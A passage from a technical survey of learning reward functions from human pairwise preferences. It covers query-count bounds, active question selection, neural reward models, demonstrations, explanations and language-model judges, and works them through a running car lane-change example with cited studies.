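In the two error-free columns, accuracy means the width of the remaining range. In the other two, it means the typical error of the estimate. The random questions in those two columns compare two durations drawn uniformly between 2.5 and 6 seconds. When some answers are wrong, choosing questions well still reduces the number needed by a factor of nearly seven, but this factor no longer grows as the required accuracy increases.

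The number of answers needed grows faster with the number of weights than the bit count suggests, because the program has to divide its answers among d − 1 directions and the errors in all of them add up. If the questions about every direction are as informative as the best lane-change question, the program needs roughly (d − 1)² / (8.8 ε²) answers, where 8.8 comes from the lane-change figures above. Four weights and ε = 0.1 then need about 100 answers instead of 26, and the cart with its 10 free parameters needs about 1,100. This calculation is also rough. It assumes β = 5 and feature differences about as large as those between the briskest and gentlest lane changes. A machine whose motions differ more would need fewer answers.

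### Ranking a fixed list of options

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, proved how much choosing questions, instead of asking random ones, can reduce the number needed to learn a person's ranking of n fixed items. Each item has a known position in d dimensions, much like a list of features. The person ranks the items by their distance from a favourite point, which the program doesn't know. Rankings by a weighted sum of features are a special case.

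The features matter because they rule out most rankings. The 36 lane changes, with durations from 2.5 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, make 630 pairs. If the passenger could rank the rides in any order, identifying the order would take at least 139 answers. If the passenger's reward is a weighted sum of smoothness and clearance, at most 631 orders are possible, and ten answers could be enough.

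Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order. It asks about a pair only if it can't infer the result from the earlier answers and the items' positions. For example, if the passenger has picked the 3-second ride over the 5-second one, the algorithm won't ask about 4 seconds against 6, because anyone who prefers 3 to 5 must also prefer 4 to 6. Once k items are in place, the chance that it must ask about a given comparison with the next item is at most a constant times d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item needs about d/k questions on average, and the total for n items is about d log n.

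If the program draws its pairs at random, it needs almost all of them to find our passenger's exact order. The questions must happen to include the two pairs whose boundaries lie just on either side of 53 degrees, and the program has to ask about 445 of the 630 pairs for an even chance of including both.

The d log n result is an average that treats all possible rankings as equally likely and assumes the person never makes a mistake. Some arrangements of items need at least n − 1 questions even in two dimensions, but these seem to be rare. In simulations with 100 randomly placed items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

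If a person answers wrongly with probability q, and repeated answers are independent, the algorithm can repeat each question and take the majority answer. This multiplies the number of questions needed for an exact ranking by 1/(1 − 2q)² and an extra logarithmic factor. The first factor is about 2 when q is 15%, 4 when q is 25% and 100 when q is 45%, so near-ties again account for most of the questions.

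If a person repeats the same mistake, asking again doesn't help. Jamieson and Nowak point out that no method can then guarantee the exact ranking, since two rankings may differ in only one pair and the person may be consistently wrong about it. To decide a pair, they compare both items with several others that probably lie between them and take a vote. They tried this on 100 sound recordings whose similarity people had judged. When the recordings were represented in two dimensions, the algorithm asked about 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with the people's judgements on 31% of pairs. A two-dimensional model fitted to all the data disagreed on 23%, so much of the error came from using only two dimensions rather than from the missing answers.

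### Guarantees for greedy questioning

*Asking Easy Questions* bounds how much information a program can lose by choosing questions one at a time to maximize information gain. A greedy program that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible sequence gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information that sequence would. If the ten best questions would yield 8 bits, ten greedy questions yield at least 5 and 23 greedy questions yield at least about 7.2. The proof uses diminishing returns, since a question adds less information when the program has already asked others. The proof also assumes a finite list of questions and ignores errors in sampling the belief.

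The bound is reassuring, but a designer can't use it to predict how long a session will take, because nobody knows how many bits the best ten questions would yield. Sadigh and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for volume removal in 2017. It is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only the volume removed, so a program that always showed the passenger the same ride twice would satisfy it without learning anything.

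### If people could say how much

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a much smaller count. For a linear reward with p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover the weights exactly. This requires the person to give a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory is than the other, and that number must equal the probability in the response model. Each answer then gives an exact equation for a difference in reward, and p independent equations determine the p weights.

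Two such answers would be enough for the lane change if the passenger could report the 62.2% and 67.8% that the earlier estimate of β got from very many repeated questions. If the passenger rounded them to 60% and 70%, the estimated angle would be 50 degrees instead of 53, and β would be about 6 instead of 5. That is a small error for two answers, but few people could report their own preferences even to the nearest 10%. The paper suggests deriving the percentages from ratings on a scale. It also warns that in practice the data should contain significantly more than p + 1 comparisons, since people usually don't know whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to choose.

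### When the program doesn't know how the machine moves

Everything so far assumes that the program can predict each trajectory without running the machine. When f is unknown, the program also has to run the machine to learn how it behaves. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore count answers and machine steps separately, since a person's time usually costs more than the machine's.

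Random dynamics raise a problem that a deterministic car doesn't have, because the policy that is better on average can lose most comparisons of single runs. Xu and colleagues describe one policy that earns a reward of 1 on a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The first is ten times better on average, but an error-free person who sees one run of each will prefer the second nine times out of ten. With three policies, such preferences can even form a cycle. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of preferring one policy's run to another's rises with the difference in their average rewards.

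Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it tries the available controls, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and asks the person to compare the resulting runs. Let S be the number of states, A the number of controls, H the number of steps and ε the acceptable loss, with total reward scaled so that the best policy earns at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the counts are:

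| | Answers | Machine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator available | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| No simulator, fewer answers | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε |
| No simulator, fewer steps | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε |
| Minimum for any algorithm | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |

The first two rows need the same number of answers, so working without a simulator requires extra runs of the machine but need not take more of the person's time. The third row involves a tradeoff between answers and steps.

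On a coarse grid with 8 sideways positions, 5 sideways speeds and 12 half-second steps, the lane change has 480 states. With 5 possible accelerations and an accepted loss of 0.1, the minimum is 240,000 answers, and the algorithm's guarantee requires about 35 million. At 44 seconds per answer, even the minimum would take a passenger four months of answering day and night. The third row would need 40 times as many answers as the second and would save almost no steps, because on this grid the term S⁴AH³/ε is far larger than the rest of either step count.

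These figures are no use for planning a session with a person, because they assume the reward can take an unrelated value for each of the 2,400 combinations of state and control, whereas the reward with two features has one unknown. They also cover the hardest case that the assumptions permit. In Xu and colleagues' test on a 4 × 4 grid, their algorithm almost always found the exact best policy when the answers were nearly error-free, with a budget of 2 to 8 runs per state, or about 120 runs in total at most. For the same grid and a loss of 0.1, the formula for the minimum gives 3,200 answers.

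*Dueling RL* (2021), by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, again assumes that the reward depends on a short list of trajectory features, and proves that the total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. In a 2023 paper on reward-agnostic exploration by Zhan and others, the machine collects a varied set of trajectories before people answer any questions. According to Drago and colleagues, Wang and others showed in 2023 that under suitable conditions an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the preference-based problem, so the theory of exploration need not start from scratch.

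*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves bounds on both the regret during learning and the quality of the final policy. The bound on the final policy suits a car that learns in a simulator before it carries passengers, since its mistakes during learning harm nobody. The algorithm uses randomness to explore, which takes much less computation than the usual approach of planning for the most favourable reward that fits the data. An improved version asks its questions in batches and picks each batch by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing measurements that together leave the least uncertainty. In experiments, this version did about as well as reinforcement learning with access to the true reward, and it needed few questions.

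### Learning from recorded trajectories

Sometimes the machine can't run again, so the program has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, first suppose that each recording has one numerical score for the whole run, with up to 1 point per step. Their algorithm needs about CH⁴/ε² recordings to come within ε of the best policy. C is larger when the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour less well. For example, C is at least 2 if the best policy takes some step twice as often as the recorded behaviour did. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² growth in the worst case.

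With 12 steps and an acceptable loss of 10% of the maximum reward, the formula gives 14,400 recordings times C. When people compare pairs of recordings instead of scoring them, the number grows with H and C in the same way but is also multiplied by constants that depend on the response model. So Ren and Xie's result supports using comparisons where scores are hard to get. It is too loose to predict how many recordings a real car would need, for the same reason as Xu and colleagues' bounds.

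Adding up the reward over the steps is essential. Ren and Xie also study goals that are met only if every step succeeds, for which any algorithm may need about 2^H recordings for a task of H steps. For example, if a combination lock offers two choices at each step and only one full sequence opens it, almost every recording ends in the same failure and doesn't show which step was wrong. Twelve steps make 4,096 sequences. A passenger who rejects any ride with a single bad jolt has this kind of goal. The designer can often avoid the problem by making the worst jolt a feature, so the program can measure it directly instead of working out from the answers which moment spoiled the ride.

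### Several people who disagree, and models that are slightly wrong

Answers from several people should average out each person's random mistakes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows when adding more people stops helping. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the machine's latest run with a run of a fixed reference policy. Each source's answer probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over all rounds. The total regret of their algorithm is about √(K/M) + ω, and no algorithm can do much better than the larger of the two terms.

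The screen that makes gaps look a fifth smaller lowers the chance that our passenger picks B over A from 62% to 52%, so each such question adds about 0.1 to ω. After 100 rounds, ω is about 10. With four passengers in front of the same screen, √(K/M) is only 5, so the screen already does more damage than random mistakes. Replacing it would help much more than adding a fifth passenger.

A program that treats the distorted answers as honest can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is about ω√K. With these numbers that is 100, the maximum possible in 100 rounds. Their algorithm avoids this by giving the answers different weights. Because these formulas leave out constants, they indicate which problem to fix first but not how large the regret will be.

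A count of the answers needed does not cover two sources of error. When the program can only estimate the machine's state, an inexact model adds an error that more answers don't remove. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* also includes an error from regularization, a small penalty on large weights that keeps the calculation stable when the questions barely vary in some direction.

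The paper also proves that the error in the state estimate stays bounded over a long run if α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) is below 1. Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap from different starting states, and κ_Φ measures the same overlap for sensor readings. Both run from 0 to 1. With κ_P at 0.8 and κ_Φ at 0.5, α is 0.5, and the error never exceeds twice what the model adds in one step. But a car that moves predictably ends up in different places from different starting points, so its κ_P is close to 0 and α is about 1 or more. The guarantee therefore suits systems whose randomness soon makes their starting state irrelevant, and is of little use for a lane change.

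### Which pairs the data contains

Two sets of answers of the same size can be worth very different amounts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace this to two quantities. The margin is the difference in true reward between two options, and a program can order a pair with a large margin correctly even if its reward estimates are rather poor. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter when the program is used. For any threshold k, they prove that

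share of pairs ordered correctly ≥ share with margin at least k − D·C/(k²λ),

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant and C reflects the flexibility of the model and shrinks as answers accumulate.

For a linear reward, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so the bound depends on the combination of weights that the questions cover worst. Suppose every question compares lane changes A and B. The answers then depend only on the difference between the two weights, and raising both by the same amount changes nothing. If the program allows weights of any size, λ is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee. If the passenger's β is known, however, the length of the weight vector is fixed, and repeating that one question enough times is enough to find its angle. The bound is a worst case and can be far too pessimistic. It also depends on D, whose value nobody knows.

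Margin and connectivity are still useful for diagnosis. In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues varied how hard the pairs were, and both very easy and very hard pairs gave low connectivity. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. They also trained separate reward models for language-model answers on four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested them all on one of the four. Training on the dataset with the largest margins, which was also the source of the test set, gave 82% accuracy, and training on the one with the highest connectivity to the test answers gave 78%. The other two datasets had reasonable margins but low connectivity, and gave 74% and 75%.

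In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a common way to produce large margins. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the program pairs it with one of the others. Larger N widens the margins but lowers the connectivity, because the same few excellent answers keep winning and middling answers are rarely compared with each other. They recommend a large N when judgements are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In their test with real prompts, 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs made with N = 2.

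The fourfold saving would probably disappear for a passenger judging rides. The paper argues that a tournament finds the best of N options in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 rides takes 15 comparisons, so picking 2,048 winners would take 30,720. The saving is real for pictures, because a person can take in 16 at a glance, but a passenger has to sit through rides one after another.

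### How much accuracy the ride needs

The 1/ε² growth in queries applies to estimating the angle of the weights, which affects the passenger only through the ride the planner chooses. If the program's estimate is 5 degrees too low, the planner chooses a lane change of 3.7 seconds instead of 3.5, which reduces the passenger's reward by about 0.004, from 0.905. An error of 10 degrees reduces the reward by 0.014, and an error of 20 degrees reduces it by 0.055. The reward is almost flat near the best ride, so doubling the error in the angle roughly quadruples the loss.

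The number of answers therefore grows much more slowly, in inverse proportion to the loss the designer will accept. Answers to fifteen well-chosen questions bring the typical loss down to about 0.004. Collecting 370 answers would cut it to less than 0.0002, but no passenger could feel the difference. A designer can repeat this calculation for another machine by simulating people with plausible weights and a plausible β, which will give a far better estimate of the length of a session than any of the worst-case bounds.

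The more favorable rate depends on the best motion changing smoothly with the weights. If the car could also brake and stay behind the truck, the planner would switch abruptly at some angle from changing lanes to staying behind. For a passenger near that angle, the loss grows in proportion to the error, so halving the loss takes four times as many answers.

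## How many answers studies have used, and ways to need fewer

For reward functions with few unknowns, researchers have asked real people for 6 to about 100 answers, and simulated people for up to 1,000. The last column of the table converts answers into time at 44 seconds each, the pace Shankar and colleagues measured. The exceptions are Palan and colleagues, who timed their own sessions, and Park and Collins, who allow two minutes of walking per trial.

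| Study | System | Reward function | Who answered | Answers | Accuracy reached | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | Lunar lander | Weighted features | Simulated | 4 | Correlation with true reward above 0.95 | 3 minutes |
| Tung and colleagues | Arm carrying coffee | Weighted features | 25 people | 6 | Median correlation 0.97 | 4 minutes |
| Merker and colleagues | Arm carrying coffee | Weighted features | 12 people | 10 per neglected feature | More reward than with an unedited starting belief | 7 minutes per feature |
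| Palan and colleagues | Arm reaching past a block | Weighted features | 15 people | 15, plus one demonstration | People preferred the result to that of five demonstrations | 30 minutes |
| Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues | Arm playing mini-golf | Gaussian process | 10 people | 15 | Predicted 74% of test answers | 11 minutes |
| Krupa and colleagues | Three masses on springs | Quadratic cost | Simulated | 20 | Predicted 92% of test answers | 15 minutes |
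| Zhu and colleagues | Overtaking car | None (controller settings) | One expert | 49 | Working controller where hand-written scoring had failed | 36 minutes |
| Katz and colleagues | Simulated car | Four features and a small network | 15 drivers | 100 | Better predictions than the four features alone for 14 drivers | 1.2 hours |
| Sadigh | Simulated car | Weighted features | Simulated | 200 | Belief close to the true weights | 2.4 hours |
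| Park and Collins | Exoskeleton | Gaussian process | Simulated | 413 | Predicted 90% of test preferences | 14 hours |
| Krupa and colleagues | Three masses on springs | Quadratic cost | Simulated | 1,000 | Predicted 99.8% of test answers | 12 hours |

Each team measured accuracy differently, so the table can't show which method learns fastest. It also can't show how many answers real people would need to give for an accurate reward, because researchers generally decided beforehand how many questions would fit into a session. They have kept asking until the reward reached a set accuracy only with simulated people.

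### Why neural reward models need more

A neural reward model is a network that maps the state at one moment, and often the control, to a reward. A trajectory's reward is the sum over its steps. The model doesn't need a hand-written list of features, and its input can be a camera image. Christiano and colleagues established the usual training method in 2017. People watch two short clips of the machine and pick the one they prefer, the network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on the network's rewards.

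The response model is the same as before, applied to the sum of the network's rewards over each clip. Many versions leave out β because the network sets the scale of its own rewards. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the person's actual answer. The value of −ln(p) is 0.16 for an answer with a predicted probability of 0.85 and 1.90 for one with a predicted probability of 0.15.

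One answer covers a whole clip, often 50 to 100 time steps long, so the program also has to work out which moments the person liked, with little information at first. Suppose a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, a modest size, replaced the two features of the lane change and took only the three state variables as input. It would have 4,481 weights, where the two-feature reward has one unknown. Many of those weights do overlapping jobs, so the network doesn't need 4,481 times as many answers. But it does have to learn from the answers facts that the designer wrote into the features in one line each, such as that a larger gap is better than a smaller one.

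A network can also return almost any reward in states that no clip showed, and a policy that maximizes the reward will tend to find those states. The clips therefore have to cover bad driving as well as good. In 2021, Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced PEBBLE, a method that learns more from each answer. Their simulated robot first explores without any reward, so even the earliest clips show varied movements. Whenever the reward model changes, the program rescores all the stored experience, so the policy can keep learning from old attempts.

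Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that learning from preferences usually takes hundreds to thousands of comparisons. They worked mainly with recordings of simulated walking robots and robot arms. Zhou and Biyik (2026) used similar recordings in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a real arm tasks such as folding shorts in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in *MAPL*.

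| Study | System | Who answered | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues, answers alone | Simulated walking robots | Mostly a scripted judge | 50 to 100 | Level with training on the true reward |
| Luu and colleagues, answers alone | Simulated arm | Scripted judge | About 1,000 | Level with training on the true reward |
| Luu and colleagues, copied answers | Simulated walking robots | Mostly a scripted judge | 10 | Score of 92.8, against 93.6 with the true reward |
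| Luu and colleagues, copied answers | Simulated arm | Scripted judge | 10 | 68% success, against 71% with the true reward |
| Luu and colleagues, copied answers | Real arm | One person | 5 and 10 | 80% and 70% success |
| Zhou and Biyik | 12 simulated tasks | Simulated person who makes mistakes | 60 | Level with or slightly below training on the true reward |
| Torne and colleagues | Real arm, four tasks | People | 239 to 325 pairs per task, several judgements each | 75% success |
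| Chen and colleagues | Simulated four-legged robot | Language model | 500 pairs | Level with or better than an expert's reward |

The true reward here is the benchmark's own scoring formula, and a scripted judge always picks the clip that scores higher.

### Choosing questions for a network

Information gain and the other rules for choosing questions need a belief about the weights, which is hard to store when a network has thousands of them. A Gaussian over the 4,481 weights of the lane-change network would need a table of about 20 million numbers to record how the weights vary together. Most researchers instead train an ensemble of several networks, usually five, on the same answers, starting each from different random weights. They then ask about the pair of clips on which the networks disagree most. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, and five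 networks give only a rough idea of which other reward functions would fit the answers.

Zhou and Biyik keep a belief over 200 numbers, relying on evidence that a network's useful weight settings lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

1. Train the network on a small starting set of answers and record its weights after each step.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights moved most.
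3. From then on, let the weights change only along those directions, so that 200 coordinates describe the whole network.
4. Keep a Gaussian over the coordinates, which needs a table of 40,000 numbers. After each answer, update it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking quantities that nobody can measure directly. The filter replaces the curved response model with a straight line near the current estimate.
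5. Draw 100 sets of coordinates, turn each into a network, and use the 100 networks to find the question with the highest information gain.

The filter needs only the newest answer, whereas an ensemble retrains on all of them. Across 12 tasks, the method ran about five times faster than an ensemble and predicted unseen answers at least as well. Picking the directions at random often worked too, which removes the need for a starting set.

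Although some methods predicted answers better than others, policies trained on the rewards from all of them ended up about equally good. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, no method predicted them well. They blame disagreement between the people, since a single Gaussian can describe only one set of tastes. That is plausible, but careless answers would produce much the same result.

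### Copying answers to similar clips

A robot's recordings usually contain far more clips than anyone will compare. Luu and colleagues extend a handful of answers to the rest. They use a video model, trained on a large collection of clips of everyday human activities, to turn each robot clip into a list of numbers. Clips that show similar movements get similar lists. They then match labelled clips to unlabelled ones by optimal transport, which finds the way to move equal piles from one set of places to another with the least total distance. Here, the distance between two clips is the distance between their lists.

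If one clip in an unlabelled pair matches the winner of a labelled pair and the other matches the loser, the program marks the first clip as better. It adds up these matches over all labelled pairs and drops any unlabelled pair whose total is too close to zero. The reward model then trains on both the real and copied answers.

Suppose our passenger has picked lane change B, which takes 3 seconds, over A, which takes 5, and the program has unlabelled clips of 2.5 and 4 seconds. If the video model arranges the clips by duration, the plan with the smallest total difference matches the 2.5-second clip with B and the 4-second clip with A. The program then marks the 2.5-second ride as better, with the highest possible confidence. But the passenger would pick the 4-second ride, which they value at 0.89, over the 2.5-second ride, which they value at 0.78. Copying answers this way works when preference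 rises steadily along the differences that the video model picks up. With few answers, it can easily go wrong when people prefer something in the middle of the range.

Steady preferences seem to be common in the benchmark tasks. The copied answers agreed with the scripted judge on 90% to 99% of pairs in six tasks, and on 67% in a seventh, where an arm sweeps a puck into a hole. Rewards learned from ten answers alone led to 31% success on the arm tasks, compared with 68% when copied answers were added.

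Luu and colleagues also trained policies with every reward set to zero. On the same four arm tasks, these policies succeeded 51% of the time on average, so a reward learned from ten answers gave worse results than no reward. The benchmark scores therefore partly reflect good behavior already in the recordings. For one set of walking recordings, policies scored 101 with no reward and 110 with the true one, which leaves little room for a learned reward to improve the score. Zhou and Biyik's tasks come partly from the same collection, which may be why their methods all led to similar policies.

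Answers from real people worked almost as well as those from the scripted judge, with average scores over seven tasks of 75.5 and 78.6. Four participants without a robotics background compared the arm clips, and the human answers for the walking clips came from an earlier study. Nearly all of the loss came from one simulated two-legged walker. On one set of its recordings, the score fell from 108 to 91, below what policies had reached with no reward. This may be because a mistake among ten answers can spread to thousands of copied ones.

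On the real arm, the method lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened a drawer in 7 of 10. With the same answers but no copying, the arm succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tuned the confidence threshold for keeping a copied answer, and someone with only ten answers has little data for tuning it.

### Starting from a demonstration

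For a simulated person, one demonstration can replace 10 to 25 comparisons. DemPref, by Palan and colleagues, assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate motions with a higher reward. It therefore starts with a belief in each weight vector w proportional to exp(β w·φ), where φ is the features of the demonstration and β now measures how well the person demonstrates. Comparisons then update this belief in the usual way.

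Suppose the passenger takes the wheel and drives lane change B. B's rewards under the 15-, 45- and 75-degree candidates are 0.59, 0.85 and 0.88. With β at 5, the belief moves from one third each to 0.12, 0.41 and 0.47. Picking B over A moved it to 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57, so here the demonstration is slightly less informative than one answer. But the lane change has only one unknown. With many features, a demonstration gives information about all the weights at once, while a comparison tests only one combination of them.

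With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref reached an accuracy that took 30 comparisons alone for a simulated car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. These tests chose questions by volume removal, and a better rule would probably narrow the gap between the two methods. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the lander but worse for the arm, which is hard to steer. If a program treats poor demonstrations as good ones, it assigns high probability to the wrong reward weights, and the comparisons then have to correct that error.

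Another weakness of the formula is that it leaves out a total over all the other motions the person could have demonstrated, which is hard to compute and differs between weight vectors. Adding 1 to the clearance of every lane change does not change any comparison or best ride, but it moves the belief after demonstration B to 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The added constant would cancel if the formula included the total. Subtracting each feature's average over the possible motions before using the formula avoids this problem.

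DemPref can also reuse the demonstration as an option in the questions. The person ranks it against two motions that the program generates, and the top-ranked option is carried into the next question. When the first demonstration was poor, 10 of these questions did as well as about 20 without the reused option for the lander, and more than 25 for the car. Rankings also help on their own. In simulation, the program learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

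Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They judged that the arm did better after one demonstration and 15 comparisons than after five demonstrations, but they didn't find the combined method easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. Nobody in the study used comparisons alone, so the estimated saving in answers comes only from simulation.

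The order of demonstrations and questions also matters. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a program gains the most information by taking demonstrations first. The program can't control what a demonstration shows, but it can fit each question to whatever is still uncertain. If it asked its questions first, some would cover things the demonstrations would reveal anyway.

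### Repairing what the demonstration missed

Demonstrations mislead when the person giving them neglected a feature. Merker and colleagues' edited starting belief, described earlier, leaves out what the demonstrations suggest about neglected features and keeps the rest. To find the neglected features, the program measures how much each feature varied across the demonstrations. A language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.

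The largest gain over the unedited belief was 30.8% more reward, after four questions. This was in a simulation where a robot carried a utensil, and the demonstrations had neglected both the utensil's distance from a bystander and the direction it pointed. The average gain was less than half as large. A version that only pushed irrelevant weights towards zero gained less, so discarding misleading evidence probably accounts for much of the benefit. Without the edit, the program uses its first questions to correct for that evidence.

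Telling the 12 participants which feature to attend to also lowered their reported workload and helped them understand the purpose of the questions better. The edited belief didn't change their workload. Participants didn't feel that they could express themselves better with the explanations, and their rankings of the four versions showed no clear favourite.

The benefit of the explanations faded in some simulations, partly because the length of the weight vector can't exceed 1. Someone who judges only the gap between car and truck will rarely make a mistake, so the program may raise the weight on clearance from the passenger's true 0.8 to, say, 0.97. That leaves at most 0.24 for smoothness, and the planner then picks the shortest lane change, 2.5 seconds. Merker and colleagues suggest directing attention to more features as the program becomes surer of the neglected ones, but leave the details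 to future work.

### Asking why, and asking about one quality at a time

Another way to learn more from each pair is to ask a second question about it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people picked one of two motions of a simulated car and then said which feature was most responsible for their choice. The method assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. Ten people answered 20 questions with the feature question and 20 without it. Each then watched the two resulting cars in ten test scenes, and they picked the car trained with the feature answers 74% of the time.

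Asking for reasons may also make the choices themselves more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, the estimated β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with reasons. For two motions that differ in reward by 0.35, this increase in β raises the chance of a correct answer from 64% to 88%, and the information in the answer from 0.06 to 0.47 bits. Part of the gain comes from easier questions, because the program tends to select pairs that differ in only a few features when it also asks for reasons.

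In our lane change, only clearance favours B, so a passenger who picks B has to name clearance, and the reason adds no information. But the program treats the choice and the reason as independent evidence, so it counts the same fact twice. With β at 5 for both, its belief moves to 0.02, 0.25 and 0.73 instead of 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57. The paper mentions an alternative model in which people name only features that favour their choice, which would solve the problem. Reasons help most when several features favour the same motion.

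Letting people skip the second question also helped. In simulation, the probability the program gave to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when people could answer "I don't know". But it fell to 0.23 when the program tried to anticipate skipped answers while choosing its questions, so a better model of people doesn't always lead to better questions, at least with volume removal. The method also needs features that people can understand, which rules out most neural reward models.

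Torne and colleagues get around this by describing qualities in words. People watch two recordings of a robot arm and judge them separately on qualities such as speed, hygiene and carefulness. The researchers chose these for three of the four real tasks, and people wrote their own for the fourth, plating a piece of toast. They came up with 41 different labels, and 295 pairs of recordings yielded about 1,477 judgements. A single network, built on a pretrained vision-language model, scores a recording on any named quality. The policy receives these scores as extra input during training, and the operator later sets them high.

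Over the four real tasks, the arm succeeded 75% of the time. With a reward learned from overall judgements, it succeeded 33% of the time for the same number of pairs, and 34% for several times as many. The toast task shows why overall judgements work badly here. If the arm picks up the toast with its fingers in one recording, and uses the spatula but drops the toast in another, people find it hard to say which recording is better overall but easy to say which is more hygienic.

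People gave these separate judgements about 1.85 times as fast as overall ones, because they watched each pair once and answered several questions about it. A pair with five judgements still takes about 2.7 times as long as an ordinary comparison. The 295 pairs for the toast therefore took about as long as 800 ordinary comparisons.

The extra judgements don't involve trade-offs, though. If the program asks our passenger which ride is smoother, they pick A, and if it asks which leaves the larger gap, they pick B. Every other passenger would give the same answers. A network can learn from such answers what a smooth ride looks like on video, which is useful when nobody has written the features, but it can't learn from them that this passenger's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. In Torne and colleagues' system, the operator settles the trade-off by setting a target score for each quality, and the researchers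 list automating that step as future work.

### Answers from language models

Chen and colleagues replaced human judges with a language model, GPT-5-mini. The model receives the robot's states and commands as text and picks the better of two trajectories. It uses separate prompts to compare how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. In simulation, policies trained on rewards learned from 500 pairs followed speed commands as well as policies trained on an expert's reward, and sometimes better. This held on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles.

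Separate questions were again easier for the model to answer. It agreed with the expert's formula on 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness, but on only 63% to 68%, depending on the prompt, when it gave one overall judgement. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer barely changed the final policy. The method saves the work of writing and tuning formulas, but writing the prompts still takes a good deal of expertise about what good walking is, such as how much to penalize small changes in the height of the robot's body.

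Accuracy here means agreement with a formula that an expert wrote. That is a sensible target for walking, where most people want much the same thing, but there is no such formula for a passenger's comfort. Our passenger prefers B to A by 0.10, and someone with the two weights swapped prefers A to B by the same amount. A model with no information about either passenger has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. More labels would only increase the program's confidence in the same mistake, and so would a stronger model, unless it had some information about the passenger.

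Chen and colleagues had to set the weights on speed, stability and smoothness by hand. They used 1.5, 1 and 0.1 on flat and hilly ground, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. Three weights leave only two unknown ratios, and people in the studies above handled problems of about that size with 6 to 15 answers. A designer could therefore use a language model for the qualities that everyone judges alike, and use the passenger's few minutes to learn how to trade them off.

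## Asking people about comfort and safety

The passenger in the lane-change example compares rides by smoothness and clearance, which stand in for comfort and safety. People have trouble answering questions about either quality. Comfort is a feeling that a picture of a ride may not convey. Collisions are easy to recognise, but they are rare and can't be staged just to ask people about them.

### Feeling a ride and watching one

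A video of lane changes A and B shows that the truck ends up 5 metres ahead in one and 15 metres ahead in the other, but it barely conveys that B pushes the passenger sideways almost three times as hard. Suppose the passenger, watching on a screen, notices only half of the difference in smoothness. They answer as if their weight on smoothness were 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the planner chooses a lane change of 2.8 seconds instead of 3.5. In the real car, this lane change pushes them sideways nearly 60% harder than the one they want, at 1.84 metres per second squared. As with the screen that shrank every gap, more answers would not correct the error.

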